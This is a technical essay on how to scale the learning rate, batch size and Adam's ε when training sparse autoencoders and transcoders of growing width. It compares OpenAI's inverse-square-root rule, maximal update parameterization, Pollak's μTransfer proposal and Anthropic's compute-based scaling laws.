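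Inverting the rule would be a serious mistake for a wide dictionary. The learning rate would grow as √n while the highest workable rate shrinks as 1/√n, so the ratio between them would grow in proportion to n. A learning rate that starts at a tenth of the limit would reach it once the dictionary is ten times as wide. At a million latents, the inverted rule gives a learning rate of 1.6 × 10⁻³. By the earlier calculation for a latent that fires after a long inactive period, a single batch could then move a decoder column by up to 1.4 when d = 768, which is more than the column's length. At the correct rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the column would move by at most about 0.02. Training with the inverted rule would probably diverge or leave many latents dead.

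### What maximal update parameterization predicts

Gao and colleagues found OpenAI's rule empirically and do not derive it. The best-known theory of how learning rates should change with width is maximal update parameterization, or μP. It prescribes how to scale each layer's initial weights and learning rate as a network gets wider, so that the layer's outputs and the changes one training step makes to them stay the same size. A learning rate tuned on a narrow network then also suits a wide one, and reusing it this way is called μTransfer.

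The predictions depend on a layer's fan-in F, the number of inputs that each of its outputs adds up:

yⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ,  with i running from 1 to F

At the start of training, the weights are independent random numbers. EleutherAI calculates in its practitioner's guide to μP that the variance of yⱼ is then F times the product of the weight and input variances. Initializing the weights with a standard deviation of 1/√F therefore keeps the outputs as large as the inputs at any width.

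The learning rate has to shrink faster than that. The gradient for the weight Wⱼᵢ is the product of the input xᵢ and the slope gⱼ of the loss with respect to yⱼ. In its first step Adam moves each weight by about η against the gradient, so for a single input

ΔWⱼᵢ ≈ −η · sign(gⱼ) · sign(xᵢ)

Δyⱼ = Σᵢ ΔWⱼᵢ xᵢ ≈ −η · sign(gⱼ) · Σᵢ |xᵢ|

The updates all push the output in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to F, while the sum of the random initial weights grows only as √F because they partly cancel each other. The learning rate η must therefore be proportional to 1/F to keep the output change Δyⱼ constant.

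Each encoder pre-activation is a weighted sum of the d input coordinates. A wider dictionary has more latents, but each still has d encoder weights, so the fan-in stays the same and the encoder's learning rate should too. For an input of length 1 with d = 768, the sum of the |xᵢ| is at most √768. If one step changes each weight by at most the learning rate η, it therefore moves a pre-activation by at most about 28η at any width.

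Each coordinate of the decoder's reconstruction is a sum over n latents. If all n contributed to the sum, the decoder's learning rate would have to be proportional to 1/n. Going from 16,384 latents to a million, μP would keep the encoder's learning rate the same and divide the decoder's by 64, while OpenAI's rule divides both by eight.

On a logarithmic scale, 1/√n lies midway between a constant and 1/n, just as 8 lies midway between 1 and 64. The best single learning rate for two layers with different needs could be a compromise of this kind. OpenAI's finding, however, is about the largest rate that converges, which should depend on the layer that tolerates less. If the decoder became unstable above a rate proportional to 1/n, the whole autoencoder would too, even if the encoder could tolerate a much higher rate.

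The theory fits better when the language model's activations also get wider. EleutherAI's documentation uses the example of GPT-2's attention outputs, which have 768 coordinates, and the inner activations of its MLP layers, which have 3,072. If both dictionaries have the same number of latents per input coordinate, the second has four times as many latents, and the inverse square root rule halves its learning rate. If the inputs have length 1, the sum of the |xᵢ| is proportional to √d, so μP also halves the encoder's rate. The two rules agree here because the number of latents n and the input width d grow together, so this agreement cannot explain a sweep in which only n changes.

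### Pollak's rules for a JumpReLU autoencoder

Tom Pollak adapted μTransfer to dictionaries in a blog post, *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), building on EleutherAI's guide. When a JumpReLU autoencoder becomes r times as wide while d stays the same, he divides the learning rate and initial variance by r for the encoder weights, decoder weights, encoder biases and thresholds. He leaves the decoder bias settings unchanged and multiplies the reconstruction by 1/r. In his example, the dictionary grows from 16 to 32 times the width of GPT-2's activations, so the learning rate falls from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

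The post reports no training runs, and a note at the top of the derivation marks it as still to be done, so the rules are a proposal. They also conflict with OpenAI's measurements because they make nearly every learning rate proportional to 1/n.

Pollak's lower learning rate for the encoder does not follow from μP. He shows that the size of the pre-activations does not depend on the number of latents, n, but lowers the rate, arguing that the encoder's gradient grows with n. Each new latent adds a row to the gradient matrix, but this does not make the existing entries larger. Even if it did, Adam would cancel the change.

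In the decoder, he corrects for the same effect twice. He argues that activations and decoder weights become correlated during training, so that their sum grows with r, and he multiplies the output by 1/r to compensate. But the lower learning rate already compensates for this. With both corrections, one step changes the reconstruction less and less as the dictionary grows:

- If the number of active latents grows with n, the change shrinks by a factor of r.
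- If the number of active latents stays the same, it shrinks by a factor of r².

For r = 64, the change in the second case is 4,096 times smaller. At r = 2, as in Pollak's example, the factors are only 2 and 4, so a quick trial at that scale might not reveal the problem.

His code also multiplies the decoder bias by 1/r, although he says in his summary that the bias needs no scaling. With this factor, the bias would have to become r times as large to represent the average activation, while still changing at the old rate.

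### How many latents count towards the fan-in

The more fundamental difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder's decoder never adds up n contributions once training is under way. Only the k active latents contribute on any token, so the effective fan-in is k. Repeating the derivation with Adam steps of size η gives

|Δx̂ⱼ| ≤ η · Σᵢ zᵢ,  with the sum over the k active latents

For inputs of length 1 and nearly orthogonal decoder columns, the squares of the activations add up to about 1 at most, so the activations themselves add up to at most about √k. With k = 32, one step changes each coordinate of the reconstruction by less than 6η, whether the dictionary has 16,384 latents or 16 million. On this reading, μP predicts that neither layer's learning rate should depend on n.

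The initialization that Gao and colleagues used gives some support for counting the k active latents. They scaled the initial encoder weights so that reconstructions started out as long as the inputs, and found that the factor needed lies between 1/√k and 1/k, with a more complicated dependence on n. One would expect this range because the length of a sum of k columns grows with √k if the columns point in unrelated directions and with k if they all point towards the input. But the scaling concerns only the size of the output at the start of training, and in their ablations it had no effect or did slight harm.

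For JumpReLU, the number of active latents changes during training. With the initial values in Pollak's code, 40% to 50% of the latents are active on the first batch, assuming inputs of length 1 or more. That is at least 9,800 in a dictionary of 24,576. The fan-in is then proportional to the dictionary width n, so a derivation based on n is appropriate. As the sparsity penalty takes effect, the number of active latents falls to L0, often a few dozen. A wide JumpReLU dictionary may therefore need a low decoder learning rate only at the very beginning, when warmup already provides one. A TopK autoencoder, by contrast, has only k active latents from the first step.

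*Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) extends μP to networks in which a fixed random selection of the weights is zero. Its rules keep activations, gradients and weight updates the same size at every level of sparsity, so settings tuned on a small dense network can be used for a large sparse one. On language models, the loss was up to 11.9% lower than with the standard parameterization, at 99.2% sparsity. This gain shows that a scaling rule can be badly wrong when it counts connections that contribute nothing.

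The method does not carry over directly from those networks to dictionaries. Those networks are missing the same weights for every token, and the remaining weights can receive a gradient from every token. In a TopK autoencoder, no weight is permanently missing, but each latent receives a reconstruction gradient from only a fraction k/n of the tokens. Using the effective fan-in corrects for the number of terms in the sum, but not for how rarely each latent receives this gradient.

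### Rare firing as an explanation of the square root

If only the k active latents count, μP predicts a learning rate that stays constant as the dictionary widens, but OpenAI found a limit that falls with width. The difference may come from how often each latent fires. The following argument is again a simplified derivation, not a measurement.

An average latent fires c = B·k/n times per batch. Suppose that one of its weights is at a distance δ from its best value. Each firing contributes a pull of size hδ towards that value, where h measures the curvature of the loss, and random noise of size s. Over the batch, the pulls add up to c·h·δ, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to √c·s. Near the best value the noise dominates, so Adam divides the gradient by roughly √c·s. The weight then moves by

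−η · (√c · hδ/s + ξ)

where ξ is a random number of size 1. The random movements spread the weight out and the pull brings it back. They balance when the average of δ² is about

η · s / (2h√c)

To keep this error constant as the dictionary gets wider, η must be proportional to √c, which equals √(B·k/n). If batch size and k are fixed, η is proportional to 1/√n.

The derivation assumes that c is well above 1. If OpenAI's sweep used the usual batch of 131,072 tokens, this holds even in the widest dictionary (65,536 latents, k = 32), where an average latent fires 64 times per batch. For latents that fire less than once per batch, the earlier calculation of movement per firing gives the same rule, because the interval between firings is proportional to n.

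This argument explains why wide dictionaries need a lower rate to reach a low final error, which is the L(N) problem, but not why they would diverge at high rates. Taken literally, it implies that they would be less likely to diverge, because the pull √c·h/s in each step is weaker for latents that fire less often, and a weak pull is less likely to overshoot. Whether the argument applies depends on what Gao and colleagues mean by a rate that converges. All 42 points in their plot have a number of tokens to convergence, so either they left out the runs that diverged, or the limit marks the point where runs still settle but at a worse error. In the second case, the argument would apply.

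The three approaches make different predictions about the two layers as the dictionary gets wider, with B, k and d fixed:

| Basis of the prediction | Encoder rate | Decoder rate |
|---|---|---|
| μP, counting all n latents | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| μP, counting the k active latents | constant | constant |
| Noise from rare firing | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/√n |

OpenAI's sweep used one learning rate for both layers, so it cannot separate these cases. Gao and colleagues found that training converged slightly more slowly when they removed the encoder bias. They thought the encoder's learning rate might be partly responsible but did not investigate. A direct test would vary the encoder and decoder learning rates independently at two widths, such as 4,096 and 65,536 latents. With seven values for each rate, that would take 98 runs, a little more than twice as many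 as the original sweep.

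## Anthropic's scaling laws and the learning rate for a compute budget

Anthropic ties the learning rate to the compute budget of the whole run, which depends on both the width of the dictionary and the number of training steps, whereas OpenAI's rule ties it to the width. Anthropic developed the method on small models and used it in 2024 to train dictionaries with up to 34 million latents.

### From a sweep to a learning rate

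With a fixed batch size and input dimension, the compute C for a run is proportional to n·S, where S is the number of steps. The same budget can therefore pay for a wide dictionary trained briefly or a narrow one trained for longer. In April 2024, Anthropic described how it looks for the best split, using activations from the third layer of a four-layer language model as its test case. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and explained how they chose the learning rate:

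1. They took the training loss as the measure of quality: the squared error plus five times the L1 term. The coefficient λ stays the same throughout because losses with different λ are not comparable.
2. They trained dictionaries with many combinations of n and S, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed.
3. For each compute budget, they found the combination with the lowest loss. The best n and the best S both grew roughly as power laws in C, with n growing somewhat faster.
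4. They then swept the learning rate at several of these best combinations.
5. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in C, and they extended this trend to larger budgets.
6. For the final dictionaries, they tried a narrow range of rates suggested by the trend and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The procedure assumes that a lower loss means a better dictionary. Anthropic found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, but it called the loss an imperfect proxy. Choosing a learning rate by loss alone could therefore favor a dictionary that is harder to interpret. Something similar happened when Anthropic tried a different sparsity penalty based on tanh, which levels off and so penalizes large activations little more than medium ones. In June 2024, Anthropic recalled that it had abandoned this penalty because the latents became harder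 to interpret, even though L0 and loss recovered had both improved. The same update suggested that the problem might be less serious in very wide and sparse dictionaries, and by January 2025 the penalty was part of Anthropic's standard recipe.

Other researchers can repeat the procedure but can't reuse its result, because Templeton and colleagues left the units off some plots for safety and competitive reasons, and they state no exponent for the learning rate.

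### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The share of dead latents rose steeply with width. The last column shows how often an average latent would fire during the test for dead latents if L0 were 300.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Average firings in 10 million tokens |
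|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 2,861 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 715 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 89 |

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that its recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead and worked without problems up to several million latents. The Sonnet dictionaries used the same basic recipe, but over a third of the latents in the middle-sized one were dead.

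Nothing published shows how much of this is due to the learning rate. Dead latents do not add to the loss directly, so a sweep that selects for low loss rejects a rate that kills latents only if losing them makes the reconstruction noticeably worse. The learning rate could therefore have contributed. OpenAI also observed, anecdotally, fewer dead latents after lowering the learning rate. But the largest of the three dictionaries had the most dead latents, even though it probably had the lowest rate, since the trend gave lower rates for larger budgets. That comparison is weak evidence too, because the width and probably the length of training also changed.

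The dead latents have at least two other possible causes. In its April note, Anthropic warned that the reconstruction error at initialization grows with width and might cause problems in very large dictionaries. The test for dead latents may also count some that fire only rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 60% chance of counting as dead, and such latents are probably more common in a dictionary of 34 million. When Anthropic published a new recipe in January 2025, it credited a different initialization and an extra loss term with reducing dead latents, and did not mention the learning rate as a factor.

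The dead latents also cast doubt on the extrapolation of width. If nearly all latents were alive in the small runs, extrapolating the fitted trend meant assuming that every added latent would be useful. In the run with 34 million latents, almost two thirds were dead by the end of training but presumably still used compute. A narrower dictionary trained for longer might have reached a lower loss on the same compute budget.

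### How a fixed learning rate can bias the sweep

The April note also warns that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps may change the trends. The direction of the bias depends on what determines the best rate:

- If it depends only on compute, a fixed rate is equally unsuitable for every combination with the same budget. The sweep should then still find roughly the right split between width and steps, although the curve of loss against compute would be distorted.
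- If it falls with width, the fixed rate suits one particular width and penalizes dictionaries further from it. The sweep then favours that width at every budget and underestimates how fast the best width grows.
- If it falls with the number of steps, the sweep favours one training length and underestimates how fast the best number of steps grows.

*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) offers some evidence on this question from language models. It examines mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Earlier studies disagreed on whether to predict the best learning rate from compute alone or from model size and the amount of data. In these experiments, the best rate for a given amount of compute barely changed, even when that compute was split very differently between model size and data. If dictionaries behaved the same way,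 Anthropic's fixed rate would have done little harm to its choice of width.

But in the same experiments, the best learning rate fell when a smaller share of the experts was active. The paper attributes this to the best batch size not growing enough to maintain the number of tokens reaching each expert. Similarly, widening a dictionary with k fixed shrinks the active share k/n, so each latent fires less often per batch. The earlier derivation of a rate proportional to 1/√n relied on the same effect. The finding about equal compute applies to models of the same sparsity, so it may not carry over to dictionaries of different widths.

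Testing this directly on dictionaries would take fairly little compute. One could fix a compute budget, choose three widths, set the number of steps for each width to match the budget, and try five learning rates at each width, for 15 runs in total. If the best rate were the same at all three widths, the fixed rate would have been harmless at that budget.

Small tuning errors matter because the loss changes slowly with compute. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, halving the compute raises the reducible part of the error by only 6%. A learning rate that raises it by 6% is therefore as harmful as halving the compute.

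This complicates comparisons between architectures. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, ran a similar sweep over width and steps for crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers with one shared set of latents. At large budgets, a crosscoder on an 18-layer model needed about twice as much compute as 18 separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. If the learning rate suited one design modestly better than the other, that could explain much of this gap.

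### Converting between compute and width

A rule based on compute can be compared with one based on width only if we know how the number of steps grows with the dictionary. Suppose that S is proportional to nˢ, for some exponent s. Since compute is proportional to n·S,

C ∝ n^(1+s)

η ∝ n^(−a) is the same as η ∝ C^(−a/(1+s))

For example, if training steps grow as n^0.6, compute C grows as n^1.6, and OpenAI's 1/√n rule for the learning rate becomes C^(−0.31). With ten times as much compute, the dictionary would be 4.2 times as wide and train for 2.4 times as many steps, at about half the learning rate. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's rule came from runs trained to convergence, whereas Anthropic stopped training where a fixed budget gave the lowest loss.

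The table gives the conversion in both directions for several values of s.

| Steps grow as | Compute grows as | n^(−0.5) in terms of compute | C^(−0.5) in terms of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | n | C^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) |
| n^0.6 | n^1.6 | C^(−0.31) | n^(−0.8) |
| n^0.9 | n^1.9 | C^(−0.26) | n^(−0.95) |
| n | n² | C^(−0.25) | n^(−1) |

Anthropic found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, which puts s between 0 and 1. Along Anthropic's compute-optimal path, OpenAI's rule would therefore give an exponent between −0.25 and −0.5, probably closer to −0.25. The Sonnet paper gives no exponent to compare with this range.

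### A rule for cross-layer transcoders

In March 2025, Anthropic published an exponent for a related kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each latent reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Anthropic set the learning rate approximately proportional to 1/√C, where C is the compute budget, and increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents. *Circuit Tracing* describes both choices as "rough best-guess estimates" from earlier experiments, not precise scaling laws.

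This rule lowers the learning rate much faster with width than OpenAI's does. If "slightly more slowly" means n^0.9, the learning rate falls as n^(−0.95), which is almost 1/n. Over the range of the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoders, from 300,000 to 30 million latents, it would fall by a factor of about 79, compared with 10 under OpenAI's inverse square root rule.

The two rules agree if the number of steps is held constant. Because C is proportional to n·S,

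1/√C ∝ 1/√n · 1/√S

so the whole difference comes from the second factor, which lowers the rate for longer runs. Some dependence on length is plausible, because jitter matters more in long runs. OpenAI's results offer little support for so strong an effect, however. If the runs in its sweep got longer in proportion to n^0.6, the 1/√C rule would predict a fall of n^(−0.8), somewhat steeper than the end points of the sweep allow. But OpenAI measured the largest rate that converges, in TopK autoencoders, so the comparison is loose.

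Compute is also an awkward basis for transferring a learning rate between language models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹, or 18 times as many. The extra latents and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger language model accounts for the remaining 2.4. The 1/√C rule would therefore divide the learning rate by 4.3 between the two models, including a factor of about 1.6 due to the larger language model alone. Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that the rule holds across models.

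On Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty for larger transcoders because L0 otherwise grew with size. Losses computed with different penalties are not comparable, so they could no longer rank transcoders of different sizes by loss, as the original procedure does.

### The recipes of April 2024 and January 2025

Anthropic also published default settings for teams that do not run their own scaling experiments. The defaults changed considerably in nine months:

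| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, λ = 5 | tanh, λ about 10 to 20 |
| λ rises during | the first 5% of steps | the whole run |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size in tokens | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | no default |
| Initial length of decoder columns | about 0.1 | about 0.58 |
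| Initial encoder weights | transpose of the decoder | transpose of the decoder, times d/n |
| Extra loss for inactive latents | none | small |

Adam's constants and the learning-rate decay stayed the same. Anthropic believed that both batch sizes were below the critical batch size.

These numbers do not test whether the learning rate should scale with the batch size or with its square root, because the activation function, the penalty and the initialization changed as well. From 4,096 tokens, the batch grew 8 times and the learning rate 4 times, which is between what a square-root rule (2.8 times) and a proportional rule (8 times) would give. From 2,048 tokens, the batch grew 16 times, and the fourfold rise in the learning rate matches the square-root rule exactly.

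Because the two recipes initialize their weights differently, the fourfold increase in learning rate makes the start of training slightly gentler for the decoder but far more aggressive for the encoder. At learning rate η, Adam's first step moves a direction with d weights by about η√d. For d = 768, that is 0.0014 in the older recipe and 0.0055 in the newer one, but as a share of a decoder column's initial length, the step fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the newer recipe gives the encoder directions an initial length of only 0.0034, so the first step can be about 1.6 times as long as the direction itself.

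The extra loss term gives inactive latents a gradient, with a coefficient of only 3 × 10⁻⁶. Under Adam, even this weak but steady gradient can produce steps of nearly η once a latent has been inactive for a long time. The learning rate therefore partly determines how quickly inactive latents become active again, which it did not do in the older recipe.

The number of active latents also changes more during training with the newer recipe, which sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at first and then raises λ throughout the run. A learning rate that suits the final sparsity may be too high at the start, because each reconstruction is then the sum of thousands of contributions. The recipe does not mention a learning-rate warmup.

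Anthropic offered the newer settings as a starting point for other groups and said it had not extensively ablated them. It had made a similar admission about the older recipe, adding that some parts could probably be simplified. In both cases it said its own learning rate varied with the scaling laws, so the published value is a fallback for when no scaling-law analysis is available.

Other teams have used similar learning rates at quite different dictionary sizes. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in batches of 4,096 tokens. The team chose these settings from experience with sparse autoencoders and did not tune them systematically. Anthropic's published test runs with the older recipe had 131,072 latents. If 5 × 10⁻⁵ was right at that width, OpenAI's rule would give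 about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a dictionary one eighth as wide.

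## OpenAI's large batches and the settings they required

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments, while other teams trained dictionaries with batches of 2,048 or 4,096. They used large batches because their largest dictionary had to run on hundreds of processors at once, which is efficient only if each training step contains a lot of work. But a larger batch changes the best learning rate and can make the usual ε too large. The runs on GPT-4 also needed gradient clipping to remain stable at high learning rates.

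### Splitting a dictionary over many processors

A dictionary of 16.8 million latents would have 25.8 billion encoder and decoder weights even for GPT-2 small, where d is only 768. At four bytes each, the weights would take up 103 GB, not counting Adam's running averages. Gao and colleagues split their largest dictionary into 512 parts of about 32,768 latents each.

These parts cannot work independently, because the processors must compare candidates at every step to find the k largest pre-activations in the whole dictionary before decoding. The team limited this communication by capping each part's candidates at twice an even share. Large language models can be trained with less waiting by giving different layers to different processors, but an autoencoder has too few layers. Processors that hold copies of the same weights and work on different tokens must also add up their gradients once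 per step, which takes as long for a small batch as for a large one.

The largest run covered 40 billion tokens, which takes about 305,000 steps at 131,072 tokens per batch and 9.8 million steps at 4,096. With the larger batch, the fixed overhead of each step is therefore incurred 32 times less often.

Batch sizes still vary widely. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 2,048 tokens for dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents, while *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) divided batches of 32,000 tokens among eight parallel processes.

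### Effects on the loss

Gao and colleagues found that batch size did not strongly affect L(N), the loss at convergence, on GPT-2 small as long as they set the other hyperparameters appropriately. It did substantially affect L(C), the lowest loss for a given compute budget. A team that trains to convergence can therefore choose the batch size that suits its hardware, as long as it retunes the learning rate.

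Gao later made the stronger claim, in a comment under *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research*, that with tuned hyperparameters, batches of 131,072 and 4,096 tokens gave roughly the same training curves when plotted against the number of tokens. This seems hard to reconcile with the result for L(C), because runs with the same curve would reach the same loss on a limited budget, unless the curves differ early in training and converge later.

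In a small experiment, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned already trained TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on 25 million tokens, with either 2 or 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. The smaller batch allowed about 12,200 steps and the larger one 760, but the differences in score on SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, were minor and insignificant. Fine-tuning may have changed the dictionaries too little for the batch size to matter.

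These batches had to contain whole sequences, not shuffled tokens, because the loss included the autoencoder's effect on the language model's predictions. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so such a batch contains less information than a shuffled batch of the same size. In the extreme case, a batch with 64 copies of every token would have the same gradient noise as a batch 64 times smaller, but would still take the compute of the full batch. Gao was 80% confident that filling a batch of 131,072 tokens with unshuffled blocks of 64 would be substantially less efficient than shuffling.

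### The critical batch size

The standard account of when a larger batch stops paying comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Let G be the gradient of the loss over all the data and Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G with covariance Σ/B. The simplest measure of the noise is

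B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

which is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large. If training always uses the best step size, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

where S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B = B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At an eighth of that size, it takes 9 times the minimum number of steps but only 12.5% more examples than necessary. On eight tasks, including image recognition and an autoencoder for images, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude.

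Anthropic says only that it believes its batches of 32,768 tokens are below the critical size, and no group discussed here has published a measured noise scale for a dictionary. Gao's comment does permit a rough estimate. By the formula for E, going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens per batch multiplies the data requirement by

(B_crit + 131,072) / (B_crit + 4,096)

B_crit is at least 1.3 million tokens if "roughly the same" means within 10%, and at least 500,000 if it means within 25%. Either figure would support Anthropic's belief, although the formula comes from a theory of plain gradient descent and the comment includes no numbers for the difference.

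The critical size also changes during training, which may explain why L(C) was more sensitive than L(N). McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in OLMo, a family of open language models, and found that it starts near zero, rises rapidly and then levels off. A large batch would therefore waste data mainly at the beginning of training. The beginning is a large share of a 500-million-token run, which lasts only 3,800 steps at OpenAI's batch size, but a very small share of a run to convergence. Starting OLMo with small batches and enlarging them later took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better loss. The same schedule might help with short dictionary runs.

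### Adjusting the learning rate to the batch

Two rules are common when the batch becomes s times larger: multiply the learning rate by s, or by √s. Which one is appropriate depends on the optimizer. Suppose that the batch is well below the critical size, so that noise dominates the gradient. The noise then shrinks as 1/√B. Plain gradient descent takes shorter random steps as a result, but Adam's steps stay the same length. Per token of training data, the movement of a weight depends on B and η as follows:

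| | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic movement | η/B | η/√B |
| Variance of random movement | η²/B² | η²/B |
| Rule that keeps both constant | η proportional to B | η proportional to √B |

For Adam, going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens therefore requires a learning rate about 5.7 times as high, not 32 times. The learning rate derived earlier for rarely firing latents also grows with the square root of B, since it is proportional to √(B·k/n). Once the batch exceeds the critical size, the gradient is already accurate, so neither rule applies and the best learning rate levels off.

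Adam's running averages also cover more tokens at a larger batch size, because β1 and β2 set their length in steps. With β2 = 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers about 4 million tokens at the smaller batch size and 131 million at the larger one. Covering only 4 million tokens at the larger batch size would require β2 = 0.968. OpenAI found no major benefit from tuning β1 or β2, so the difference probably does little harm.

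### Latents that fire once in a million tokens

A single noise scale for the whole dictionary describes frequent latents well but rare ones badly. If a latent fires on a small fraction p of tokens and receives the same gradient each time, its own noise scale is about 1/p, because its gradient is zero on all the other tokens. For a latent that fires once in a million tokens, the noise scale is therefore about a million tokens. It would be even larger if the gradient varied from one firing to the next.

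B_simple for the whole network is an average of the individual latents' noise scales, weighted by the squared size of each latent's mean gradient. If all latents receive gradients of similar size when they fire, the weights are proportional to p². For example, a dictionary might have 1,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens and a million latents that each fire on one token in a million. Its overall noise scale would be about 110 tokens, although nearly all its latents have a noise scale of a million tokens.

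First dividing each gradient by Adam's √v gives the rare latents more weight and raises the figure in this example to about 91,000. McCandlish and colleagues tried this kind of correction on ordinary networks and reported mixed results. For dictionaries, measuring the noise scale separately for groups of latents with similar firing rates would be more informative. On this account, a batch of 131,072 tokens is large enough to waste data on the frequent latents but far too small to waste it on the rare ones.

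The closest experiments on rare parameters come from advertising. *CowClip* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained networks that predict whether a user will click on an item. Almost all the weights in these networks belong to embeddings, which are vectors that each represent one user, product or other category, and most categories rarely appear. Enlarging the batch from about 1,000 to 8,000 examples lowered AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 0.21 percentage points with the square-root rule and 0.20 with the linear rule. Merging all but the three most common categories in each field reduced the drop to 0.01 with either rule, which is good evidence that rare categories caused it.

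Zheng and colleagues argue that the learning rate for rare embeddings should not change when the batch size grows. A batch s times larger is s times as likely to contain a rare category, so that category's embedding is already updated in s times as large a share of steps. But when they left the learning rate unchanged for the whole network, AUC fell by 3.21 points. Keeping the embedding rate unchanged worked once they raised the rate for the rest of the network, strengthened a penalty on large weights and, for the largest batches, clipped each embedding's gradient separately. Dictionaries usually have no such penalty, so the result does not transfer directly.

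Adam's behaviour suggests a less extreme answer for dictionaries. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, the earlier formula gives the movement per firing for latents that always receive the same gradient. The last column shows how much η would have to rise to keep that movement constant at the larger batch size.

| Latent fires once in | Movement per firing, B = 4,096 | Movement per firing, B = 131,072 | Required increase in η |
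|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 14.7η | 2.8η | 5.3 times |
| 10 million tokens | 30.2η | 8.6η | 3.5 times |
| 100 million tokens | 31.6η | 23.1η | 1.4 times |

The square-root rule is still nearly right for latents that fire once per million tokens. The argument for an unchanged learning rate holds only for latents so rare that the usual test would count most of them as dead. If η rises by the full factor of 5.7, those latents will take larger jumps than before and may become harder to revive.

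### When ε is too large

Adam's ε is supposed to be negligible next to √v, the typical size of a weight's gradient. With large batches and rare latents, it may not be. Gao and colleagues average the gradient over the batch, as is usual, and note that its root mean square can then become so small that Adam's steps start to depend on the scale of the loss. Ignoring noise, a weight whose gradient has root mean square r moves by η·r/(r + ε):

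| Root mean square of the gradient | Step at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step at ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91η | 0.99η |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50η | 0.94η |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09η | 0.62η |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01η | 0.14η |

In many experiments, OpenAI set ε to a sixteenth of its usual default, and they reduced it further for some of the largest runs to be safe. Once ε was small enough, the results were not very sensitive to it, and further tuning brought no significant benefit.

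A rough estimate shows why teams with small batches may never notice the problem. Assume inputs of length 1 with d = 768, an activation of 0.18 and a reconstruction error of length 0.5. One firing then gives a decoder weight a gradient of about 0.0065 before averaging over the batch. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens and each batch has B tokens, the root mean square of the gradient over many steps is about 0.0065·√(p/B). For a latent that fires once in a million tokens, this is 10⁻⁷ at 4,096 tokens per batch and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at 131,072. The default ε shrinks the step by 9% at the smaller batch size and 36% at the larger one. With OpenAI's ε, the reduction at the larger batch size is only about 3%.

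Small differences in code can matter more than the batch size. If a program averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates instead of summing it, every gradient becomes 768 times smaller. At the larger batch size, the same latent would then move by 0.2% of η with the default ε and by 4% with OpenAI's. Multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as dividing ε by that constant, so either change would correct these small updates.

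Language models have a similar difficulty, because their gradients tend to shrink as models grow and training progresses. *FAdam* (2024) cites a recommendation of ε = 10⁻¹⁵ for large models and proposes setting ε automatically to 1% of the gradient's root mean square, with an upper limit of 10⁻⁸. In a sparse autoencoder, that rule could still make the rarest latents' steps too small if the average covers a whole weight matrix. A latent's gradient is roughly proportional to the square root of its firing frequency, so a latent that fires 10,000 times less often than the typical one would have gradients 100 times smaller. Their root mean square would equal ε, which would halve the latent's steps.

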